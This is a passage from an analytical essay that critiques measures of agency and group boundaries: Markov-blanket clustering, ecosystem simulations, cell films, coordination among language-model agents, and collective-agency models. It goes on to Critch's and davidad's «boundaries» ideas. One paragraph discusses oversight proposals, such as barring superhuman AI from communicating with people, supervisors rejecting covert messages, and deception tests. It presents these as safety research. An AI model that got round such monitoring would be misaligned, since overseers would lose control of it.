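The pair of memories then fails the check. Their next values will record the present light, which also helps to predict the sensors' next readings, and this leaves 0.21 bits. The program therefore merges all four variables into one cluster, which passes. Two clusters with one panel each would also pass, because a panel's next memory depends only on its own sensor, but the program never tries that division. Recording the sunlight wouldn't help either, since step 2 uses plain mutual information, which doesn't account for common causes. The panels are like the radio audience, except that here a blanket test has confirmed them as one agent.

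Unplugging one panel would show that the others keep working without it. Zarncke points out that people run a similar test when they prod something to see whether it evades them, but he left such experiments out of this version.

Zarncke lists several other problems. The program needs many samples and tends to misclassify variables that rarely change, so he altered the simulated machines to avoid rare changes. Real agents have many such variables, and step 1 could drop a smoke alarm, as Engel and Malone's procedure could a moderator who rarely steps in. Unrecorded common causes can also shift a boundary or hide an agent altogether. He worries most about a system based on a language model, which may be spread over several computers and depend on human operators. If agents change their behaviour during the recording, the record mixes old and new behaviour.

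The computation needed also grows combinatorially with the number of variables. Zarncke replies that people recognise agents in complicated scenes fairly well, so an efficient method must exist. The argument is reasonable, but people can interact with things and have a lifetime of experience with agents, whereas the program gets one unlabelled table. He says the method doesn't yet discover agents in real-world data, and the Foresight Institute's 2026 project profile, *Gunnar Zarncke*, still describes such a method as something to develop.

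### Species that persist together

In *Information dynamics and the emergence of high-order individuality in ecosystems* (August 2025), Hardik Rajpal and colleagues compared scales more systematically. They calculated Krakauer's A*, which measures how well a system's present state predicts its next one, for groups of 1 to 15 species in the Tangled Nature model, a simulation in which species evolve together.

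Each species in the model is a string of ten zeros and ones, so there are 1,024 possible species. About a quarter of the possible influences of one species on another exist, and each has a random strength J between −1 (harmful) and 1 (helpful). At every step, the program picks an individual at random and kills it with a probability of 20%. It then picks another, which reproduces with probability

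p = 1 / (1 + e^−H), where H = (33/N) Σ J·n − N/143

Here N is the total population, and the sum runs over the other species, each with population n and influence J. The last term represents competition for limited resources. When an individual reproduces, each digit of its offspring's string flips with a probability equal to the mutation rate. An offspring with any flipped digit belongs to a different species.

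In an ecosystem of 475 individuals, a species with no helpers has an H of −3.32 and reproduces 3.5% of the time, far below the 20% death rate. If a species that makes up a tenth of the population helps it with a strength of 0.6, its H rises to −1.34 and it reproduces 21% of the time. Species in the model therefore survive largely because other species help them. A set of species can remain stable for many generations until a mutant destabilizes it, and after a period of turmoil a new set takes over.

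The researchers ran 10,000 simulations of 100,000 generations for each mutation rate. They ranked the possible groups from most to least populous and sampled about 10,000 groups of each size, although their methods section allows for up to 100,000. They scored each group by dividing A* by the number of species in it.

| Mutation rate | Offspring that stay in their parent's species | Group size with the highest average score |
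|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.03 | 74% or more | 5 or 6 |
| 0.04 | 66% | 3 |
| 0.042 | 65% | 1 |
| 0.045 | 63% | 1 |

At low mutation rates, groups of three to nine species all scored higher per member than single species did. At rates of about 0.05 and above, no stable populations formed and the scores fell towards zero. The scores for different group sizes were already fairly close at 0.03 and 0.04, so a small change was enough to alter the ranking, which is why the drop in the top-scoring group size from three species to one looks abrupt.

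Dividing by group size assumes that unrelated species would each add the same amount to A*. If the sampled groups contain the same mix of species as the singles, a higher score per member means that the groups predict themselves better than their members do separately. But larger groups that contain steadier species can score higher without any interaction, as Nora and Otto did when the immobile Ivo joined them. The researchers ranked the groups by population to reduce such differences.

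Another reason they give for dividing by group size is that estimates of mutual information are biased upward when there are many variables. That bias grows with the square of the group size, so the division removes only part of it. With 10,000 simulations this hardly matters, because chance adds only about 0.003 bits to the total for a group of six. An ecologist with 100 yearly counts from one real lake would have to allow for about 0.26 bits.

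The best evidence that interactions matter comes from a control version of the model, in which every species influenced every other equally and no organisation beyond pairs appeared. In the original model, the high-scoring groups of six had very lopsided relationships, many of them between predator and prey. This fits the idea that species can hold one another's numbers steady.

Of the four studies, this one comes closest to using a measure to choose the scale, and the chosen scale changes with conditions inside the system, as one would hope. But the result is an average over thousands of groups. It gives the size at which groups tend to predict themselves best, but doesn't identify which six species belong together. That size may also include outsiders like Ivo, so a group of six may really be four partners and two outsiders.

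Rajpal and colleagues also measured outside influence coarsely, by reducing everything outside a group to its total population. This number would stay the same if a hundred predators replaced a hundred prey, so the study can underestimate how much the surroundings improve a prediction of the group's future based on the group alone. The method compares 10,000 histories of an ecosystem, but a real lake has only one.

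### Cells in a chamber

Ikegami and colleagues placed single living cells of *Tetrahymena*, a swimming organism common in ponds, in chambers 0.8 millimetres wide and filmed them until each founder had become eight cells. Each family had 15 cells across four generations (1 + 2 + 4 + 8), so seven families gave 105 cells. The researchers measured each cell's kinetic energy, half the square of its speed, ten times a second. They used the average kinetic energy of the other cells in the chamber as the cell's environment.

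The researchers calculated A* − A, where A* is how well a cell's present speed predicts its next speed, and A is how much the present speed adds to the prediction once the neighbours' average is known. They estimated the mutual information with a nearest-neighbour method, which judges how densely the data lie around each point from the distance to the eighth-closest point, and so avoids sorting speeds into arbitrary bins. Using the third, fifth, tenth or twelfth-closest point instead gave much the same averages. To see what chance would produce, they shuffled the neighbours' data in time 50 times for each cell and recalculated.

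A cell counted as *coupled* if it shared information with its neighbours and A* − A was clearly above the shuffled values. It counted as *closed* if it shared information but A* − A was within the range of chance, and *independent* if it shared no detectable information.

| Phase of the cell's life | Coupled | Closed | Independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 97% | 1% | 2% |
| Middle | 38% | 27% | 28% |
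| Last | 75% | 13% | 10% |

The middle row covers 98 cells because it excludes the seven founders, which had no neighbours. The 27% is 26 of those cells. The researchers conclude that the community comes first and individuals emerge from it, a view they call Community First Theory.

The word "closed" is misleading here, because Krakauer and colleagues use it only when nC, the environment's added contribution, is zero. By the identity from the section on individuality,

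nC = I(X′ ; C) − (A* − A)

where X′ is the cell's next speed and C is the neighbours' average. If A* − A is zero while the neighbours' average still helps to predict the cell, nC is above zero. So the 27% are cells to which the neighbours do add something, and Krakauer's theory would count them as open. Ikegami and colleagues depart from that theory on purpose, since complete isolation would also make nC zero. For them, a real individual stays in touch with its surroundings while its own past remains just as useful for predicting it.

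That is a defensible idea of individuality, but it makes the category depend on a null result. A noisier or shorter film would make it harder to distinguish A* − A from zero, so some coupled cells would be classed as closed. The quantities are also small. In the middle phase, a cell's own speed gave an average of 0.94 bits of information about its next speed, and the neighbours' average speed gave 0.05 bits.

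The 97% may have a simpler explanation than a strong community, which is that the cells in a chamber divide at about the same time. Cells move slowly just after dividing, so they would slow down and speed up together even if each had a chamber to itself. The researchers left out the early and last phases when they compared daughters with their parents because they considered those phases confounded, and the same objection applies to the coupling they measured. Shuffling the neighbours' data in time doesn't rule out this explanation, because it destroys the shared rhythm along with any real interaction. A better control would match each cell with neighbours from another chamber at the same stage.

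The result also depends on the time step. When the researchers averaged the speeds over blocks of ten frames, or one second, the mean of A* − A in the middle phase rose from about 0.03 to 0.12 bits. The last phase had the same mean at the original frame rate, when 75% of the cells counted as coupled. The researchers nevertheless describe the middle-phase values as close to zero throughout.

Daughter cells in the closed group moved less like their parents than coupled daughters did, and the difference was just significant after correction (p = 0.041). The comparison of all three groups fell just short of the usual threshold (p = 0.051). The share of closed cells ranged from 7% to 43% across the seven families. Families with a higher share tended to change more between generations, but with so few families this could easily be chance (p = 0.17). These results suggest a link between how a cell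 relates to its neighbours and how it inherits its behaviour, but they don't show that the community causes the differences.

### Ten language models and a number

Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, started with known groups and tested whether their members acted together. Ten copies of a language model each guess a whole number from 0 to 50, and the guesses have to add up to a hidden target. The copies can't communicate and aren't told the group's size. Their only feedback is whether the total was too high or too low.

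If all ten agents reason alike and make the same guess, their guesses can't add up to a target such as 123. The total is 120 if they all guess 12 and 130 if they all guess 13. Seven agents have to guess 12 while the other three guess 13, so the members must come to behave differently without agreeing to do so.

Riedl used GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025, and ran 200 groups with each of three prompts. The plain prompt gave only the rules and some advice on guessing. The second also gave each agent a persona, such as a Serbian engineer who likes classical music. The third added an instruction to consider what the others might guess and to complement them.

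He calculated several quantities from the guesses and the group's error, the amount by which the total missed the target:

- *Pair synergy* is the information about two agents' next guesses that their present guesses give only jointly.
- The *whole-group score* is how well the group's error predicts its next error, minus the sum of what each agent's guess predicts about it.
- *I₃* is the information that three agents' guesses together give about the group's next error.
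- *G₃* is I₃ minus what the best two of those three give.

Pair synergy and the whole-group score were above chance across the full sample, and the whole-group score was also above chance with each prompt. If either were enough to identify a coordinated group, the plain groups would qualify too. Pair synergy was least common with the third prompt. Riedl distinguished the third prompt's groups from the others by I₃.

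| Prompt | Groups with significant pair synergy | I₃ after correction |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 37% | Not above zero (p = 0.97) |
| Persona | 44% | Not above zero (p = 0.85) |
| Persona and thinking about others | 18% | Above zero (p < 10⁻¹³) |

With the third prompt, what a few members did was clearly related to what the whole group did next. More of these groups also had members with lasting differences, such as one who regularly guessed high. G₃ was about zero, so adding a third agent provided almost no information beyond that from the best pair. Riedl concludes that the stability came from agents aligning with a common signal, not from complex combinations of three agents. This goes against the natural expectation that a true group must have a lot of synergy.

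A high I₃ doesn't by itself show useful coordination. When ten agents alternate between all guessing 12 and all guessing 13, any one of them perfectly predicts the next error. I₃ is then 1 bit, the maximum with two possible errors, even though the group is stuck. Riedl corrected for this by shuffling the record in blocks of two rounds and subtracting the shuffled record's I₃. Such a shuffle leaves a perfect alternation unchanged, so its corrected I₃ is zero.

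Like the radio audience, the agents all receive the same message, in this case "too high". But unlike the listeners, they help produce it through their guesses, so one agent can influence another through the total. Riedl also assigned the prompts at random, so he could attribute the difference in I₃ to the prompt. He could not have done so by only observing existing groups.

The pair synergy results are less secure because they reversed when Riedl changed what he subtracted from the data. He divided the guesses into two levels, high and low, and repeated the analysis with three. After he removed steady trends over time, the plain and persona groups still showed synergy and the third prompt's groups did not (p = 0.99). When he then subtracted the behaviour of simulated agents that halve the range each time and ignore one another, only the third prompt's groups showed synergy (p = 0.025). He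 considers the second comparison better, and it does remove more of what uncoordinated agents would do anyway.

The coordinated groups did not clearly perform better either, as success rates didn't differ significantly between the three prompts. Neither synergy nor redundancy (information that several agents duplicate) predicted success by itself, but groups with more of both did better (p = 0.014). Riedl takes this to mean that a group needs common aims as well as different roles.

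Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest model, solved the task in only 5.5% to 14% of groups and mostly swung between too high and too low, yet its I₃ was significant in the combined test. Qwen3 succeeded in 51% to 71% of groups but had no significant I₃. Some Qwen3 agents had trouble finishing their reasoning. After learning that 8 was too low and 9 too high, they looked for a whole number in between, not realising that the others had changed their guesses. Riedl got them to finish by telling them to repeat their last guess if they kept reconsidering. He also notes that all these results come from one task.

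Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, use the experiment to argue that a group's behaviour is emergent only if there is synergy in what its members reveal about the outcome. This standard makes vague claims of emergence testable, but it is a weak requirement for counting a group as one being, because the plain groups also met it.

Riedl knew which ten agents formed each group, whereas *Hidden Coalitions in Multi-Agent AI* tries to find the groups among agents that are already separate. Its method splits the agents in two so that the mutual information between pairs on opposite sides is small compared with the total on each side. It can then split each side again. Because the method can always find a split, even among agents with no groups, the researchers divide the average information within the sides by the average between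 them. A ratio near 1 means there is no real boundary. Someone has to choose how high the ratio must be to justify another split.

The method recovered groups that the researchers had built into simulated agents. One test had twelve agents in three groups of four, with two pairs in each group. But each agent received its group's target and its pair's target as inputs, and no signal from the other agents. After training, an agent's internal state depends only on its inputs. Members of a group can then share up to 2 bits through the group's target, which has four possible values, and partners in a pair can share up to 4 bits through both targets. The method would likewise group solar panels exposed to the same changing sunlight, even though the panels don't interact.

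### What each study fixed in advance

| Study | Variables | Candidate groups | Time step | What the calculation could determine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zarncke | Every variable of the simulated machines | Clusters with high mutual information | One simulation step | Number of agents and their parts, for a given tolerance |
| Rajpal and colleagues | Population of each species | Sets of 1 to 15 species, ranked by population | One generation | Best average group size |
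| Ikegami and colleagues | Speed of each cell and the average for its neighbours | Single cells | 0.1 seconds, with longer blocks as a check | How each cell relates to its neighbours |
| Riedl | Guesses and the group's error | Known groups of ten | One round | Whether a group coordinates |

Only Zarncke did not decide in advance which variables belong together, and his program grouped agents that merely behaved alike into a single agent. The other three studies avoided that mistake by starting with units that someone had already identified. A species was a string of digits, tracking software had separated the cells, and each language model had its own prompt. In all four studies, the researchers also chose the basic time step. A generation or a round of guessing is a natural choice only if one already knows what is reproducing or guessing.

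Riedl and Rosas acknowledge that the choice of parts, target, timescale and measure of redundancy is "not given by the theory", and they write that researchers should justify their choices and check whether other ones give the same answer. Such checks can reveal that a result depends on a choice, as the change from two levels to three in Riedl's own data shows, but they don't determine which choice a researcher should make.

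The *Tetrahymena* films would allow a stricter test. Someone could give a program the brightness of each point in the film, without the cell tracks, and run it at several frame rates. Comparing its output with the tracks would show whether it had found the cells, and whether it had also reported the eight-cell community as a being of its own. Zarncke's program would probably fail at the start, because it assigns each variable to a single cluster for the whole recording, and the cells swim from one point to another.

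## Whether a bounded group is an agent, and whether its boundary should be protected

Suppose a program did find the cells in the *Tetrahymena* films and also reported the eight-cell community as a being of its own. That would make the community a unit, meaning that its members are connected to one another and something separates them from the rest of the world. The result wouldn't show that the community is an agent, which acts to bring things about, or that anyone ought to protect its boundary. The group proposal doesn't separate these claims, and moves from shared information to a shared being, then to a membrane that people should defend.

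Being a unit, being an agent and deserving protection don't always go together. A boulder is a unit but does nothing. A price-fixing cartel is both a unit and an agent, since its members plan together and punish anyone who cheats, but competition authorities are right to break it up. A patient in a deep coma isn't acting, but the hospital still has to protect her.

### Rocks, firms and crowds

A rock's boundary is sharper than a person's and usually lasts longer, so a sharp, lasting boundary isn't enough to make something an agent. Requiring that an agent can recover from damage would exclude the rock but not a puddle, which closes up again after someone steps in it. Requiring a steady exchange with the surroundings would also exclude the rock, but not a solar panel. Critch avoids this problem in *«Boundaries», Part 3a* by defining living systems instead of agents, because he thinks living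 systems are "often not very agentic".

The commenter who proposed group membranes wanted a metric that identifies agents, and suggested *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) as a comparison. That paper defines agents roughly as systems that would change their policy if their actions influenced the world differently. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider. A firm probably is one, because it would change its prices if it learned that customers had become more sensitive to price.

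In their worked example, a mouse in the middle of three squares chooses to go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it ends up on the chosen side only 75% of the time. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time. Choosing right therefore wins the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and choosing left with probability 0.3. If an experimenter changed the setup so that the cheese was usually on the left, and the mouse had enough time to find out, it would switch to the left if it were an agent.

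A further test separates acting for a purpose from merely reacting. The experimenter makes the mouse's choice irrelevant, for instance by putting the mouse on a random square whatever it chooses. If the mouse was choosing a side to get the cheese, its choice should stop depending on where the cheese is. Ice cream also reacts to being taken out of the freezer, but it would melt whether or not melting had any effect.

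The remote company passes both checks. Suppose it can sell travel insurance to 100 people at £10 or to 80 people at £15. It charges £15, which brings in £1,200 instead of £1,000. Then a price comparison website opens, and only 50 people will pay £15. The company cuts its price to £10. If a regulator fixed what customers paid regardless of the company's price list, the website would give the company no reason to change the list.

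Whether something is an agent can depend on how much of its history we include. A thermostat would keep turning on the heater in a cold room even if the heater had started to cool the air. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known the heater would do this, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent, but not the thermostat alone. Similarly, a branch office that just applies head office's price list is an agent only when taken together with head office.

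Crowds are harder to classify. Football fans leaving a ground all walk down one street, and if the police close it they take another. A careless version of the test would count the crowd as an agent because it changes route, although each fan is only trying to get home. A better version would change what the crowd's joint movement brings about without changing what any one fan can achieve alone. Suppose 300 fans on the same street would block an ambulance route, but one fan more or less makes no difference. People who only want to get home would carry on, while a walking club that had agreed to keep the road clear would take another street.

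### The company or its employees

Kenton and colleagues' procedure starts with variables that someone has chosen, and they acknowledge that the choice affects which agents it finds. It finds the company if the variables are the company's price and profit, but finds ten employees if the variables are their individual decisions and separate bonuses.

The procedure can also merge separate agents. It assigns decisions to the same agent if they serve the same goal variable, so a human and a robot that share a goal come out as one agent. Kenton and colleagues call this result incorrect and hope to fix it. Someone who believes in shared beings might prefer to keep it, but would then have to count two strangers who want the same candidate to win an election as a single agent. Our ten employees would be one agent if each cared only about the company's total profit, and ten if each cared only about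 their own bonus.

A more promising example is an *actor–critic* system, a kind of AI that learns in two parts. The critic's goal is to predict accurately how much reward each action will bring, and the actor's goal is to choose an action with a high prediction. In a detailed model these are two agents, and neither aims at the reward itself. In a coarser model that leaves out the critic, there is one agent, which aims at the reward. A company could work the same way. Suppose an analyst earns a bonus for accurate profit forecasts, and a salesperson earns one for offering whatever has the highest forecast. The company pursues profit even though neither employee does, because when customers' tastes change, the forecasts change and so do the offers.

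Kenton and colleagues regard both models as accurate but don't give a general rule for when the coarser one is legitimate. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, supply one. They count a group as an agent when treating its joint actions as rational and goal-directed successfully predicts what it does. To make this exact, they compare a detailed model of the members with a simple model of the group. One can change something in the detailed model and summarise the outcome, or summarise the change and work out the outcome in the simple model. The two must agree:

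P(summary of the detailed outcome after change y) = P(simple outcome after the summary of y)

This has to hold for every change that the summary covers, including no change at all. The researchers prove that it holds for the actor–critic system. A commenter on Demski's post also wanted this kind of agreement between models for moving boundaries.

They then tested the idea on five simulated countries with 1,000 citizens in total. Each citizen wants a certain amount of pollution from their own country, because it brings economic benefits, but dislikes the world total. Each country's citizens vote on how much it pollutes. The researchers changed the citizens' preferences, as a tax or a campaign might, and tried to predict the new pollution levels by treating each country as one player with its own preferences. They compared these predictions with a baseline that ignored the change in citizens'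 preferences.

| Voting rule | Error when each country is one player | Baseline error | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (voters pay for the cost their vote imposes on others) | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% |
| Median of the citizens' votes | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% |
| One citizen, picked at random, decides | 5.077 | 4.645 | −9.3% |

The countries have citizens and borders under all three rules. The results differ because of how the countries settle disagreements, which a measure of their boundaries could easily miss. Part of the error in the last row is unavoidable, because nobody can predict whom the draw will pick. Jørgensen and colleagues present the simulation as a proof of concept and chose simplicity over realism. They also gave the model each citizen's country, so it didn't have to find the groups.

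Under their definition, anything is a rational agent if its goal is one that every outcome satisfies equally, so a rock with no preferences is perfectly rational. To close this loophole, they call an agent *non-trivial* only if its behaviour changes in some circumstances. They prove that a group can't be a non-trivial agent if none of its members' ways of behaving respond to anything else in the model. One condition of this result is that the simple model distinguishes between the circumstances the group reacts to differently. If a group stays in when it snows and goes out when it rains, but the simple model records both as "bad weather", a snowy winter would look like a change in the group's policy.

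This result settles a case that has been a problem for several measures. The radio listeners follow the coin nine days in ten, whatever else happens, so they aren't an agent, however much information they share. But the theorem can only rule groups out, so a group whose members do respond isn't necessarily an agent.

Philosophers often require more than successful prediction. According to *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (2026), List requires an agent to have representations of how things are and of how it would like them to be, and the capacity to act on both. On such a view, a corporation is itself an agent, and its agency is more than the sum of its members' agency. The remote company qualifies fairly easily because it has accounts, a sales target and staff who act on them. Jo and Kim's friendship has a calendar and an agreement to go to the next rehearsal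 together, which might be just enough, but their separate wishes to sing with each other explain everything the friendship does.

### A flock and two predators

Maisto, Nuzzi and Pezzulo (2025), in *What the flock knows that the birds do not*, argue that joint agency can arise among members with no concept of a group. They simulated 100 birds on a 10-by-10 grid. Each bird heads in one of four directions and infers its heading from its neighbours, following Friston's free energy principle. In the paper's example, the headings gradually aligned and a Markov blanket formed around a flock. Some birds made up the flock's interior, others its sensory and active parts, and the rest were outside it.

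A predator then appeared twice, each time for one step and at a different random place. The first attack came at step 5, before a large flock had formed, and the second at step 35. Birds that sensed the predator fled in random directions and spread their stress to their neighbours. Maisto and colleagues ran the simulation 500 times and excluded 32 runs in which the birds hadn't calmed down before the second attack. The flock lost its alignment faster at the second attack, even though stress spread by the same rule both times. They suggest that information may travel more efficiently through a large flock. A simpler explanation is that the birds were still lining up at step 5, which hid the disruption at first, while at step 35 they had a lot of alignment to lose.

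The main result concerns synergy between pairs of birds. In 1,000 runs, the researchers calculated what each of the 4,950 pairs of birds revealed about which quarter of the grid the predator had appeared in. Single birds revealed nothing detectable. Averaged over all pairs, synergy was above chance only for the second predator. Synergy between adjacent birds was above chance for both predators. At distances of three and five squares, it was above chance only for the second predator, and at seven squares it was above chance for neither.

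Maisto and colleagues interpret this as collective knowledge that goes beyond what individual birds have. The finding may just reflect how orderly the flock was. When nearly all the birds fly the same way, two neighbours flying in different directions suggest a nearby threat, whereas such differences are normal among birds that haven't lined up yet. An observer could locate the predator by comparing birds, but the analysis doesn't show that anything in the flock uses this information. The researchers call the knowledge implicit and say the flock has no model of its own collective behaviour.

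The simulation also can't show whether the flock would pass Kenton and colleagues' test. The predator never catches a bird, so fleeing has no consequences that an experimenter could change. The researchers built random flight into the birds, so the birds would presumably keep fleeing even if staying still were safer. The researchers base their claim of joint agency mainly on the blanket, but it is easy to find blankets around things that aren't agents.

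### Whether a friendship's value gives it a membrane

The commenter also had an argument for group membranes that starts from value instead of information. It came in reply to the point that people don't care about most Markov blankets. The commenter accepted this, but maintained that the moral value of a relationship with a friend means that the friendship has a membrane. The argument needs some steps that the comment leaves out:

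1. The relationship has moral value.
2. That value belongs to the friendship, as something over and above the two friends.
3. Anything with moral value of its own has a membrane.
4. So the friendship has a membrane.

Few people would deny the first step, but the second is doubtful because the value could belong wholly to the friends. List takes this view of organisations. Suppose Jo and Kim lose touch, each finds an equally good friend, and neither misses the other. If all the value belonged to Jo and Kim, nothing is lost. Many people would feel that something is, and the commenter's argument depends on their being right.

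The third step, which infers a membrane from value, fails as stated, because an hour of quiet on a summer evening has value but no membrane. Restricting the step to things that act would exclude the evening, but then someone would have to show that the friendship itself acts, beyond what the friends do. The reverse inference, from a membrane to value, also fails. Random groups of pupils in a school class all have perfect boundaries by Critch's measure, but nobody has a reason to preserve them.

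The argument also runs in the opposite direction from the one premise 5 needs. The metric was supposed to find beings from physical data, but here one must already know that a friendship is valuable to conclude that it has a boundary. Davidad's safety plan, as *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?* describes it, follows the same order, starting from moral patients (beings that matter for their own sake). According to *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation*, AI systems could respect human boundaries without valuing humans as ends in themselves. But people would still have to decide whose boundaries the systems should respect.

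A weaker argument, which doesn't require a friendship to matter for its own sake, works better. If a friendship does two people good, others have a reason not to cut off the calls and letters that keep it going. A boundary around the pair helps to describe what others should leave alone, as it did for the two sisters.

Protecting the outside of a group may not help those inside it. *Getting traction on the deontic feasibility hypothesis* quotes davidad as saying that his plan could prevent deaths from violence or pandemics but probably not from cancer, because cancer is inside the Markov blanket and treating it would conflict with preserving the boundary. A person with cancer can at least ask for treatment. But a family contains several people, and a rule that kept all outsiders away would shield a violent father from the police. The father violates his child's own boundary, so a theory that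 protects both the family and the child has to let the child's boundary take priority. The same post argues that following any finite rule, such as not interfering with others' boundaries, could still end in a dystopia.

### Endings and consent

The commenter recognised that a membrane can dissolve without harm to the individuals, as when guests go home after a party or school friends gradually stop writing. A measure of shared information can't distinguish these endings from harmful ones. Cara and Dan, the friends with the daily text message, share 0.32 bits about their whereabouts. This falls to zero whether Dan loses interest or a neighbour jams his phone.

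The LessWrong post *boundary violations vs boundary dissolution* distinguishes an action that violates a boundary from one that destroys it. Injecting someone with harmless saline, stealing from a house, or entering a closed country illegally is a violation. Injecting someone with poison, burning down the house, or overthrowing the country's government is a dissolution. The post treats preventing dissolution as more important. That is right for bodies, because a person dies when their body dissolves. But the members of a group can survive its dissolution, as guests do when a party ends, and a guest may well mind having a coat stolen more than the party ending early.

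Critch's account of survival doesn't fit parties well either. He requires a living system to make decisions that keep it going, so a party that its hosts have planned to end at midnight fails that standard from the start. The important questions for a group are how it ends and what the ending does to its members. For example, a party can end because police raid it or because guests leave to catch the last bus, but only the raid overrides what the guests had decided.

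Members can also disagree about whether to end a group. If Kim wants to leave the friendship and Jo doesn't, protecting the friendship from Kim would mean holding her in it. A cult that stops its members from leaving may have a very well-preserved boundary, so a theory that rates groups by how intact their membranes are could rank it above an ordinary club. Protection therefore makes sense at most against outsiders, not against members who want to leave.

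Critch illustrates consent with two paramecia, Alex and Bailey, single-celled organisms that sometimes exchange DNA. Alex's decision rule includes opening its own boundary to Bailey. If Alex does so in a way that lets Bailey's decision rule keep operating, and Bailey opens up too, DNA crosses Bailey's boundary without violating it, because the crossing follows Bailey's decision rule.

A company that shows its accounts to an auditor is in a similar position. A hacker might copy exactly the same files, so the difference is whether the company decided to open its books, not how much information leaves it. But for a group, somebody has to say what counts as its decision. If Jo gives a stranger the password to the shared calendar without telling Kim, she has acted on her own decision rule. Whether the pair has consented depends on whether they had agreed that either could share it, and most friends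 never discuss such things.

Acting in accordance with someone's decision rule is also a weak standard for consent. In Critch's sense, a decision rule only describes behaviour, so a pensioner's rule may include handing over her savings to anyone who tells her a convincing lie. A fraudster who tells her one then acts in accordance with her rule. Critch also requires that a system's choices keep its rule valid, which would rule out a fraud that left her unable to run her own life, but not one that she could afford.

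Critch also speculates that respecting boundaries is more than respecting preferences. He suspects that colonies of living systems tend to develop standard protocols for respecting boundaries, because everyone can understand a boundary through general concepts such as mutual information and causation. He thinks this could be made into a theorem, but he doesn't prove one. If he is right, boundaries could deserve respect because they are easy to agree on, whatever one thinks of the value of their contents. This favours skins over group boundaries, since the members of a group may disagree about who belongs to it, as a family might about a lodger.

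His model for how a powerful non-human institution should treat people is the Belmont Report, which sets out ethical principles for US research on human subjects. It emphasises respect for the autonomy of persons. A company's board can't consent to a medical experiment on behalf of its employees.

### Breaking in from outside

Davidad's criterion for piercing handles endings better than shared information does. A boundary is pierced when the prediction error of its model rises relative to that of a model that allows direct influence from outside. In the case of Cara and Dan, the model of their friendship gives an 82% probability that Dan joins Cara on any day, which leaves an average error of 0.68 bits a day.

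Suppose the neighbour jams Dan's phone and Dan decides by tossing a coin. He now joins Cara on half of all days, and the friendship model's error rises to 1.38 bits. A model in which the neighbour affects Dan directly would predict 50%, with an error of 1 bit. The gap between the models has grown from zero to 0.38 bits, so the neighbour has pierced the boundary. If Dan instead tosses a coin because he has lost interest, the friendship model's error also rises to 1.38 bits. But nothing outside the boundary explains the change, so the second model does no better and the gap stays at zero.

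The criterion gives less protection to people who are already cut off. Davidad notes that pouring more concrete around someone who is effectively imprisoned would cause no additional prediction error. By the same reasoning, if a second neighbour switched on another jammer, it would cause no additional prediction error in Dan's friendship.

Advertising shows a deeper weakness, which davidad admits. An advertisement doesn't pierce a boundary if it affects people in ways that a model of normal human interaction already predicts. A stimulus far more powerful than anything before it would pierce one, but he considers the existing patterns in advertising "already pretty bad". A model based on a world full of manipulation treats manipulation as normal. Friendships are especially exposed to this because talk holds them together. Someone could separate Cara and Dan without jamming a phone, perhaps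 just by telling Dan that Cara laughs at him behind his back. Any realistic model of friendship includes gossip, so this might not count as piercing their boundary.

Davidad therefore wants additional criteria against psychological harm. One option is to forbid autonomous superhuman AI systems from communicating with people. Human-level AI supervisors would reject any action they could interpret as a meaningful message. Another option is to test for deception, which would require a model of what people believe. A participant in the discussion replied that a ban on communication was probably unrealistic because companies and countries already use such systems as weapons in economic competition.

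### Rules that look only at the membrane

All these difficulties bear on the unproved conjecture from the first section, that a condition on the membrane alone will most likely be too weak or too strict. The conjecture concerns conditions picked at random, and damage in it means anything that moves what is inside the membrane towards an outcome it likes less.

Suppose ten kinds of message can reach a friendship, of which three would harm it and three are necessary to keep it going. There are 1,024 possible rules about which kinds to let through, and only 16 of them, or one in 64, block everything harmful and admit everything necessary. The proportion shrinks as the number of harmful or necessary kinds grows. But this count doesn't show that the good rules are hard to find.

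A limited version of the conjecture is easy to prove. Suppose two pairs of friends have identical phones and receive the same invitation to a pub each week. The first pair would drift apart without these evenings. The second pair are recovering alcoholics, for whom the invitation is dangerous. A rule based only on the message must either admit or block it for both pairs, so it fails one of them. No rule of this kind can suit beings with identical membranes and opposite needs. This doesn't prove the full conjecture, because real membranes often reflect what is inside them. For example, the second pair may have blocked the pub's number, and a rule could take that into account.

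Critch's standard for the paramecia depends on a decision rule, which takes the interior as an input as well as the membrane. Because the standard is not a condition on the membrane alone, the conjecture wouldn't rule it out even if somebody proved it. But to apply the standard to the two pairs of friends, we would have to know how each pair decides about invitations, and we can't tell that from the invitations alone.
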